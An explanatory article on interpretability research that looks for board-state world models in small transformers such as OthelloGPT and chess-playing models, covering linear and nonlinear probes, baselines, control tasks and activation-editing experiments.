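# Recovering world models and task structure from the internal representations of small transformers

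## What is a world model in a small transformer, and why look for one?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers trained on text. Far smaller transformers, trained only on the moves of a board game, can learn to predict legal moves almost without error. Researchers have found that the numbers such a network computes while making a prediction contain a usable record of the board, which they call a world model. The network isn't given the board or the rules. It develops the record during training, presumably because the record helps it predict the next move.

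The finding bears on a dispute about language models in general. Sceptics hold that good prediction may rest on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols that does not reflect the process that produces them. Others think that networks build internal models of that process. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied the question in the board game Othello, where a researcher can check the answer. Most later work studies the network they trained, OthelloGPT.

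### From moves to activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT receives a game as a list of squares. Each square has its own token, the unit of input, except the four centre squares, which are never empty, so there are 60 square tokens in total.

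Suppose an Othello game begins C5, C4, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White's reply on C4 traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. Black now has five legal moves (B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3). D3 is legal only because D4 is white and D5 is black. The vocabulary has no token for either square, so a correct prediction depends on facts that are not stated in the input.

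The network first converts each token into a vector of 512 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. OthelloGPT has eight layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Following Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, one layer's work at position $t$ comes to two additions:

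$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_t^l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $x_{\le t}^l$ stands for the streams at positions up to and including $t$.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes query, key and value vectors from the stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current stream. In the example, a first-layer head can add the information that Black has already played C5 to the stream at the position of C4. Nanda and colleagues found heads in OthelloGPT that attend only to one player's moves at a time, alternating between odd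 and even positions as the turn changes.

The MLP works within a single position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. This lets neurons combine facts. For example, "D4 is white" and "D5 is black" together make D3 legal, but neither is enough alone. After the eighth layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for each token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The vector at each layer and position is called an activation, and researchers search these activations for the board.

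The network has about 25 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal play. Its top prediction is an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had simply memorised games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data and trained a new network. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could legally continue the opening C5, C4 even though it had not been trained on any game that began that way.

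### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents, such as "White has a disc on D4". Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions in activation space. If $d$ is the direction for this feature, the dot product $x \cdot d$ should be high when the disc is there and low otherwise. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the stream should change the later computation as if the disc were there.

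The hypothesis suits the architecture. Since the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, any linear reading of it splits into one term per component:

$$x \cdot d = \sum_{c} (\text{output of } c) \cdot d$$

A researcher who has found $d$ can therefore ask which head or MLP supplied the information. Nanda and colleagues described the hypothesis as controversial and without conclusive empirical support at the time, and offered their Othello results as evidence for it. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that even when a property can be read linearly from a network, the network may also encode information nonlinearly and use it later.

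### What counts as a world model

For Millière and Buckner, a world model is a representation that preserves the structure of the state it stands for and has a causal effect on the network's output.

In the running example, the first condition is that some part of the activations changes with the board. When White's move flips D4, the part that represents D4 should change, and the parts for squares that kept their colour should not. The second condition concerns what happens when a researcher edits the part for D4. If D4 were black instead of white, D3 would no longer be a legal move, while B4 and F4 would become legal. If the network uses its record of the board, editing D4 from white to black in that record should change its predictions in the same way.

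A network can encode the state of the world without using that encoding to choose its output. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of OthelloGPT. A version with one layer and one head played legal moves about 95% of the time and encoded the board linearly, but interventions showed that it did not use this encoding to choose moves, while a four-layer version did.

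Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn the idea into equations. Let $\alpha$ map a world $w$ to the input data, let $f_1$ be the first part of the network, up to some layer, and let $f_2$ be the rest. The activations contain a model of the world if some simple function $g$, for instance a linear one, recovers a simplified state $\varphi_1(w)$:

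$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

For Othello, $w$ is the game in progress, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, and $\varphi_1(w)$ is the board. The world model is causal if the recovered state also determines some aspect of the output. In practice, the equations hold only approximately.

Two further conditions screen out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the state from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. The first condition matters in Othello. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves so far, since a square fills when its token appears and never empties. We therefore learn little about the network by finding occupancy in its activations. A disc's colour is a much better target because it is a nonlinear function of the moves.

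High accuracy is not part of the definition of a world model. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the move sequence in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, "world model" usually means a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *WoW* (2025), a work on robots and other embodied systems, gives a typical definition, which without its term for high-level plans is $s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$. An Othello version would take a board and a move and return the new board. Engineers build such a function in as a module, or train one for the purpose, so they know where it is. By contrast, nobody built a world model into OthelloGPT, so researchers have to find out whether it has one.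 A record of the current board is enough to count, even if it can't be used to simulate moves that nobody has played.

Researchers still use the term "world model" differently. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use it for any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. This definition covers only the first of Millière and Buckner's conditions, though their experiments also test the second. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that a board position is only half of a game, and that researchers should also ask whether the activations reflect the rules by which positions change.

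### The test tasks

Othello is the simplest of the popular games for this purpose. Its game tree is far too large to memorise, yet each square has only three possible states. Because the training games are random, the network only has to predict which moves are legal, not which are good.

Chess has more kinds of piece than Othello, and human games reflect the players' intentions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studies a transformer with OthelloGPT's architecture, trained on 16 million human games from Lichess in ordinary notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"). The model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Twelve types of piece on 64 squares give 768 possible facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". The model's 512-dimensional residual stream has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, too few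 to give each fact its own. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it is one reason features are hard to separate.

Mazes differ in that the input gives the whole layout, so a model doesn't have to infer where the connections are. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) write each maze as a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each, followed by a start, a target and the shortest path. The mazes contain no loops, so only one path is correct. The two models they examine have six layers, width 512 and about 19 million parameters. "Stan" uses learned position embeddings and solves 96.6% of mazes, while "Terry" uses fixed rotary embeddings and solves 94.3%. The question is whether each model gathers the scattered pairs of coordinates into a map that it then uses.

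A Sudoku solving trace lists cells and their digits in the order a solver fills them. The state after each step includes the digits already on the grid and, less visibly, the digits still possible in each empty cell. A program can compute both.

The most abstract task is predicting the output of a hidden Markov model. This process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, and the network receives only the tokens. An ideal observer could not identify the hidden state with certainty, but could calculate the probability of each one. A perfect predictor needs this distribution, called the belief state. The belief state varies continuously, so recovering it means finding a point in a space of probabilities rather than a set of yes-or-no facts. Cao and colleagues cite work showing that transformers represent the belief state linearly in the residual stream.

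### Why small models, and how far they generalise

These tasks all have a known answer. Nobody has a list of the features that a good method should find in a large language model, so researchers have had to judge methods by proxies, such as how faithfully a method rebuilds the activations or how easily another language model can describe its output. For a board game, Karvonen and colleagues define a property as a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1, and they can compute it after every move of every game. One OthelloGPT input of 59 moves automatically yields 59 × 64 = 3,776 labelled squares. The rules also determine what should happen after an intervention, because a program can list the legal moves on the altered board, even if no legal game could reach it.

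The ground truth describes the game, however, and the network may represent the game in different terms. In OthelloGPT, for example, linear classifiers did badly at predicting whether a square was black or white, but were nearly perfect when Nanda and colleagues used them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed, that the network does not represent the property, or that the researcher chose the wrong property. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the researcher's preconceptions.

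Finding a world model in a small transformer does not show that a large one has one too. Millière and Buckner argue that a network trained on text would learn a world model only if the text contained enough information about the world and the improvement in prediction outweighed the difficulty of learning the model. Neither condition is guaranteed, since networks tend to rely on shortcuts as long as those shortcuts still improve prediction. A model of the real world would also be far harder to learn than a model of a 64-square board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which operate on only some inputs.

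The caution applies even between models of the same size. Cao and colleagues recount a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that an OthelloGPT trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, does not treat the same board as the same state when different moves lead to it. Small models are therefore useful mainly for testing methods. If a method cannot recover a chessboard that researchers can check square by square, they have little reason to trust it where they cannot check. Success on the chessboard is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a language model's features may be of a different kind.

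### Two ways to search

Spies and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can assume a form for the world model and test for it, usually with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from activations. Or the researcher can first look for structure, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then interpret it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

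A probe tests only for a property that someone chose in advance, and it can succeed on information that the network never uses. A sparse autoencoder may find a property that nobody thought to test for, but it may also return many directions unrelated to the board. Many of the directions that Karvonen and colleagues found reflected only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens.

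Spies and colleagues prefer autoencoders because, they argue, these require no assumptions about the form of the world model. That seems too strong, since using an autoencoder means assuming that each activation is a sum of a few directions. They also relied on the known structure of the task when they trained decision trees on labelled examples to find which dictionary entries represented connections in the maze.

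## Can a linear probe read the state of the task?

Linear probes read OthelloGPT's board far more accurately with the labels "mine" and "theirs" than with "black" and "white". The two sets of labels differ only in that the first depends on whose turn it is. Even a high score needs several checks before it counts as evidence about the network.

### How the probe works

Training a probe leaves the transformer unchanged. A researcher runs recorded games through the transformer, saves the activation after a chosen layer at every move, and pairs each activation with the true board, which a program computes by replaying the moves. The probe then learns to predict the board from the activation. For Othello, the probe consists of 64 classifiers, one per square, and each predicts which of three states its square is in.

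Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, write the classifier for square $s$ as a matrix $W_s$ with three rows of 512 weights. Multiplying it by the activation $x_t^l$ gives three scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

$$z_s = W_s x_t^l, \qquad p_s(c) = \frac{e^{z_{s,c}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{s,c'}}}$$

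Each row of $W_s$ is a direction in activation space, so the full probe has 64 × 3 = 192 directions and 98,304 weights. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state $c^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\ln p_s(c^*)$$

Suppose the three scores for a square are 4, 1 and −2. The probabilities are then about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. If the first state is the true one, the loss is 0.05. If the second is true, the loss is 3.05, and training shifts the weights to raise the second score.

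Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer. They had 3.5 million games, but their linear probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They stopped training when the loss on 512 validation games no longer improved, and then measured accuracy on 1,000 further games.

Keeping the test games separate from the training games is important. A move in Othello fills one square and flips 2.2 discs on average (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*), so two successive boards differ on only about three of the 64 squares. If a researcher pools all positions and splits them at random, most test positions have a near-copy from the same game in the training set, and the probe may score well by memorising it. Li and colleagues split their data at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. The leak seems to have had little effect on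 their result, since Nanda and colleagues later fitted the same kind of nonlinear probe and reached 98.7% at the best layer, compared with 98.3% for Li and colleagues.

### From black and white to mine and theirs

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, and their linear probes did poorly. The error rate was 20.4% at the best layer, not far below the 26.7% of a linear probe on an untrained network with random weights. They then tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer:

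$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the probe's error fell to 1.7% after layer 7 of OthelloGPT. The same probe's error never fell below 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represented the board nonlinearly.

Neel Nanda suspected that Othello-GPT had a simpler, linear representation underneath. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* recounts how he noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This pattern makes sense if the neuron tracks whose disc is whose rather than colour, because the player to move changes every time.

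OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rule applies to each. After the opening C5, C4, Black is to move, so the black disc on D5 is "mine" and the white disc on D4 is "theirs". If Black now plays D3, D4 turns black and the turn passes to White. D5 is now "theirs" although it is still black, and D4 is still "theirs" although it has changed colour.

Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour $c$, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product $m \times t$. There are four cases:

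| Player to move | The disc is | $m$ | $t$ | Colour, $c = m \times t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | theirs | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | black |

Plotted with $m$ on one axis and $t$ on the other, these cases are the corners of a square, and the two black cases sit at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the white ones. Suppose a linear score $am + bt + k$ were positive for both black cases and negative for both white cases. Adding the scores of the black cases gives

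$$(a + b + k) + (-a - b + k) = 2k > 0,$$

while adding the scores of the white cases gives

$$(-a + b + k) + (a - b + k) = 2k < 0.$$

No number $k$ satisfies both. The same holds in 512 dimensions if the network stores $m$ and $t$ as directions but does not store their product.

A probe with a hidden layer avoids this obstacle, because two ReLU units are enough to compute $|m + t|$, which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda conjectures that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues did something similar. If so, the network did the hard part by working out who owns each disc after all the flips, and the probe added one multiplication.

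Nanda tested the idea by training linear probes on odd moves only or on even moves only. Within each set the same player always moves, so colour and ownership differ at most by a sign. The probes' accuracy was nearly perfect. A probe trained on one set also worked reasonably well on the other after Nanda reversed its output.

The original scores fit this explanation too. In the data of Li and colleagues, 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76.5%. The linear probes for black and white scored between 77% and 80% across the layers, and about 75% when Nanda and colleagues repeated the test. The probes seem to have read which squares were occupied and very little about colour.

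A linear probe trained on the new labels is more accurate than even the nonlinear probe trained on the black and white labels. The table below gives the accuracies, in per cent, after each layer. The last row comes from Nanda and colleagues, and the others come from Li and colleagues.

| Probe and labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
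| Linear, black/white/empty | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0 to 7, but the columns most likely describe the outputs of layers 1 to 8. Their figures are within 0.1 points of those for the eight layers in an independent replication, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. An accuracy of 90.9% means almost six wrong squares per board, and 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. The network evidently builds up its record over several layers. Lee and colleagues also reached 99%, both with ordinary linear probes and with a smaller probe that builds its directions from shared parts.

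Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy drops towards the end of a game. They could not tell whether the network fails to compute the full board late in the game or does not need all of it. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of their nonlinear probes also depended on how long a square had been in its current state, and was highest for squares that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago.

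Linear probes can also read other properties of the game. Cao and colleagues found that they can read whether a move was legal, and Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on each move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of flipped discs it finds. The score rose from 75% at the first layer they tested to 97% at the sixth.

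They also traced the "empty" direction to attention heads in the first layer. When a square's token appears in the input, these heads write a vector into the residual stream at later positions. This vector points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 is exactly opposite). The probe separates empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% immediately after.

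### Chess boards and the skill of the players

Li and colleagues had less success with an OthelloGPT trained on championship games, where their nonlinear probes never got below 9.4% error. Perhaps a network forms a clear record of the board only when its training games are random. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that about 130,000 championship games were too few. Karvonen turned to chess, where 16 million human games were available, and trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict game records one character at a time.

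The chess probe also has 64 classifiers, but each has 13 classes: blank, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, which keeps the turn constant within each set. The training and test sets each held 10,000 games that the transformers had not been trained on. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. The figure was about 75% on untrained networks.

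That 75% is less impressive than it sounds, since at least half the squares of a chessboard are always blank. The F1 scores for individual pieces separate the trained and untrained networks more clearly. They were at least 0.97 for every piece in both trained models and 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained ones. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller model. The larger model gave a slightly more accurate board, but did not reach a comparable level until layer 12.

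Human games also reflect the players' skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from positions between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so any guess near the middle did fairly well. Karvonen then trained a probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on its untrained counterpart. Unlike the board probe, the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. Skill probes on untrained networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen could not explain.

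A probe can also be less accurate because the researcher chose the wrong unit to probe for. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), linear probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell beat chance but never reached perfect accuracy.

### Seven language models without a board probe

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the Othello work to seven kinds of language model: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time.

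They did not train classifiers on board labels, because they consider probes prone to spurious correlations and uninformative about how a model arranges the board as a whole. Instead, they compared the models with one another. They ran the same partial games through two models, took the vectors $F_1$ and $F_2$ from the final layer of each, and looked for a linear map that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

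$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

Yuan and Søgaard fitted the map to matched pairs from 1,000 games in one version and learned it without pairing in another. For models trained on random games, the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors on test games ranged from 74% to 93% with pairs and from 73% to 97% without. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

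Yuan and Søgaard's comparison is better evidence that different architectures learn similar representations than that those representations encode the board state. Two models' representations might be similar because both encode the latest move or how far the game has gone. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their top choices in random games were still illegal, so the similarity can hardly come from an accurate representation of the board in each. Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the square closest to the predicted move in a model's embeddings is its neighbour on the board. These examples suggest that the embeddings reflect some of the board's layout, but not which discs are where. The comparison therefore adds to the probe studies but does not replicate them.

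### Probes on untrained networks and on raw moves

Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, and a probe can use it. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) therefore recommends comparing a probe's score with baselines, such as the scores of the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and of a constant guess.

Baselines can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a randomised network scores only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score 53%, and a properly fitted probe should do at least that well. Li and colleagues' baseline of 71% to 73% is harder to beat, although it applies to the labels black and white.

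Brodjian and colleagues added a baseline that bypasses the network and fits the probe to the raw sequence of moves. They trained one transformer on standard Othello and one on each of three simpler variants, and labelled the discs mine and theirs throughout. In two variants, a player may place a disc next to any of their own. In two, discs never flip. The score is

$$\text{Probe Skill} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{trivial}}}$$

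where, for Othello, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's error rate and $L_{\text{trivial}}$ is that of always guessing each square's most common state. A score of 1 means no errors.

| Rules | Linear probe on raw moves | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 |
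| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The network trained without flips under the standard placement rule scores best in the last column, but this alone doesn't show that it has a world model, because a probe does just as well on the raw moves and on an untrained network. In that variant, every game fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. The probe only needs to recover which squares are filled and whose turn it is. In standard Othello, the probe makes about an eighth as many errors on the trained network as on the raw moves, which is good evidence that the network computes the effect of the flips.

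Nonlinear probes can have the same problem. In a second environment, two discs drift across a plane and the network receives only a one-dimensional picture of them. A small nonlinear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one (the scores were within 0.03 of each other). The exception was a variant in which discs vanish for several frames, so the network has to track their positions while they are hidden.

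### Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A powerful enough probe could extract the moves from an activation and compute the board by itself. Its score would then reflect the probe's abilities and not the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. The tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

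$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on arbitrary tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on real parts of speech may therefore come from greater capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was the usual remedy, did not reliably raise selectivity. The linear probe can also memorise a good deal, as its 71.2% on arbitrary tags shows.

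Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Control tasks do not transfer neatly to board games. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that extending them to whole sentences is less clear. An Othello board depends on every move so far, and nearly every test position after the opening is absent from the training games. If a researcher gave each position an arbitrary label, memorizing those labels would not help a probe on the test games, and its control score would be close to chance whatever its capacity.

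Recent studies of small transformers use adapted versions of the random-label control. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) compares each probe with one fitted to fixed random labels, and also applies the probe to the raw input. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that run the same block of layers several times. It splits the data by prompt, subtracts the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels from that of the original probe, and calls a state decodable if the difference is at least 0.5. If shuffling breaks every link between activation and label, this difference measures improvement over guessing more than resistance to memorisation.

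Some researchers disagree that a probe should be weak. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that arbitrary labels make a control task unnatural, and that the best model for such a task only memorises. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Belinkov summarises the wider argument as follows. A probe estimates how much information the activations carry about a property, and a weak probe underestimates it, so researchers should use the most complex probe.

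In Othello, the moves determine the board, so any activation that preserves the moves carries complete information about the board, even in an untrained network. Measuring that information is therefore of little interest. To find out how much of the calculation the network has already done, researchers have to limit what the probe can compute. They disagree about how to build a control, but Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that control tasks and the alternative proposed by critics of those tasks are nearly equivalent in theory and lead to very similar choices of probe in practice.

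A third option is to score a probe on both its accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If two probes are equally accurate, one that relies on memorisation should require more bits.

By these standards the Othello result holds up well. On untrained networks, the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues improved on the linear one by at most 2.5 points. If it could compute the flips itself, it should have done much better there, unless the random weights obscured the moves. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" cannot even do the single multiplication that converts between colour and ownership.

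### Properties that are readable by accident

A probe may also succeed because the property it predicts correlates with something else the network represents. Karvonen's skill probe is a possible example. Karvonen applied it to 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players, even though no weak player had chosen those moves. The probe may respond to bad moves or merely to unusual positions, both of which correlate with a low rating in ordinary games. We cannot tell from its 90.5% accuracy which of these the network represents.

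A network can also encode a property that is useless for its task. Belinkov describes experiments with language data in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Nanda adds that a probe may pick up a by-product of some other calculation, or a later feature that the network computed from the one being studied. This was not a problem in OthelloGPT. Its representation of the board was complete by layer 4, and a probe trained at layer 6 still found directions that worked for editing the board at layer 4.

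None of these controls can establish that the network uses the information the probe reads. Researchers fit the probe after the network is trained, and the probe's score does not depend on the network's predictions. For instance, a probe could read the board from the one-layer version of OthelloGPT, but the network did not use that information.

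## Does the model use what the probe finds?

To test whether a network uses the board that a probe reads from it, researchers change the network's internal representation of the board during a run and check whether the predicted moves change as the rules of Othello require. In OthelloGPT they do, almost without error. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the researchers make the change.

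### Why decoding is not evidence of use

In one experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes did considerably better than chance even at predicting a property that was random noise. They did worse on networks with smaller activation vectors, perhaps because smaller vectors have less room for irrelevant information.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu used a probe to read the board from the last two layers of an eight-layer Othello network with 99.5% accuracy, but editing the board at those layers did not affect the network's next move. The residual stream is a running sum, so information the network no longer uses stays there unless a later component cancels it.

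*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. Interventions do not always confirm these hypotheses. Belinkov describes one study of language models that used a probe to alter activations and concluded that the network used what the probe had found. Another study removed a property by repeatedly training probes and deleting the directions they found, and concluded that networks do not always use the properties that probes find.

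### Editing one square

The standard test on OthelloGPT changes the record of a single square. In the game that opens C5, C4, it goes as follows.

1. Choose a square and a new state for it. Black is to move and D4 is white, so the probe labels it "theirs". The edit will make it "mine".
2. Compute the legal moves on the edited board. On the real board they are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. With a black disc on D4 they are B3, B4, C3, E3, F3 and F4.
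3. Run the network on the unchanged moves C5, C4. At the latest position, add the probe's direction for "D4 is mine" to the residual stream.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and list the moves that the network now predicts.
5. Count the false positives (predicted moves that are illegal on the edited board) and the false negatives (legal moves that are missing from the prediction).

Lee and colleagues write the third step as

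$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \frac{w_{s,c}}{\lVert w_{s,c} \rVert}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w_{s,c}$ is the row of the probe for square $s$ and state $c$, and $\alpha$ is the scale, which sets the strength of the edit. The edit raises the probe's score for "D4 is mine" by $\alpha \lVert w_{s,c} \rVert$. It also shifts the score of every other square whose direction is not at right angles to this one, so a strong edit can disturb squares that the researcher meant to leave alone.

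Interpreting an error count requires a null baseline, which is the number of errors the unedited network makes when its predictions are compared with the legal moves on the edited board. In the example, the unedited network still predicts the five original moves, so it makes three errors, with D3 as a false positive and B4 and F4 as false negatives. A perfect edit would reduce the count to zero. An edit that only damaged the network would be unlikely to lower it, because arbitrary moves rarely match the edited board's legal moves.

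### The editing experiments

Li and colleagues had only a nonlinear probe, which does not supply one direction to add. They used gradient descent instead. Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the activations, but here they froze the weights and adjusted the activation until the probe reported the edited board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

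In this formula, $\alpha$ is the size of each step. They made the edit after one layer, let the network compute the next layer, and edited again, continuing through the last layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best. An earlier start disturbed layers that had not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while a later start left too few layers to compute the new moves.

They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The second set matters because the network cannot have learned a response to those boards from its training games.

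Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition at each layer, using their linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". They changed the colour of discs and also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors per edit.

| Edit | Null baseline | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
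| Gradient descent, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, changing a disc's colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracting "flipped" from a disc just captured (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Both groups took the network's top N moves as its predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Every false positive therefore comes with a false negative, so an edit that produces any errors produces at least two. An average of 0.10 errors per edit means that at least 95% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

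The "flipped" edit in the last row is less successful, but it still removes about 70% of the errors. This suggests that the network uses its record of which discs have just been flipped as well as its record of the board.

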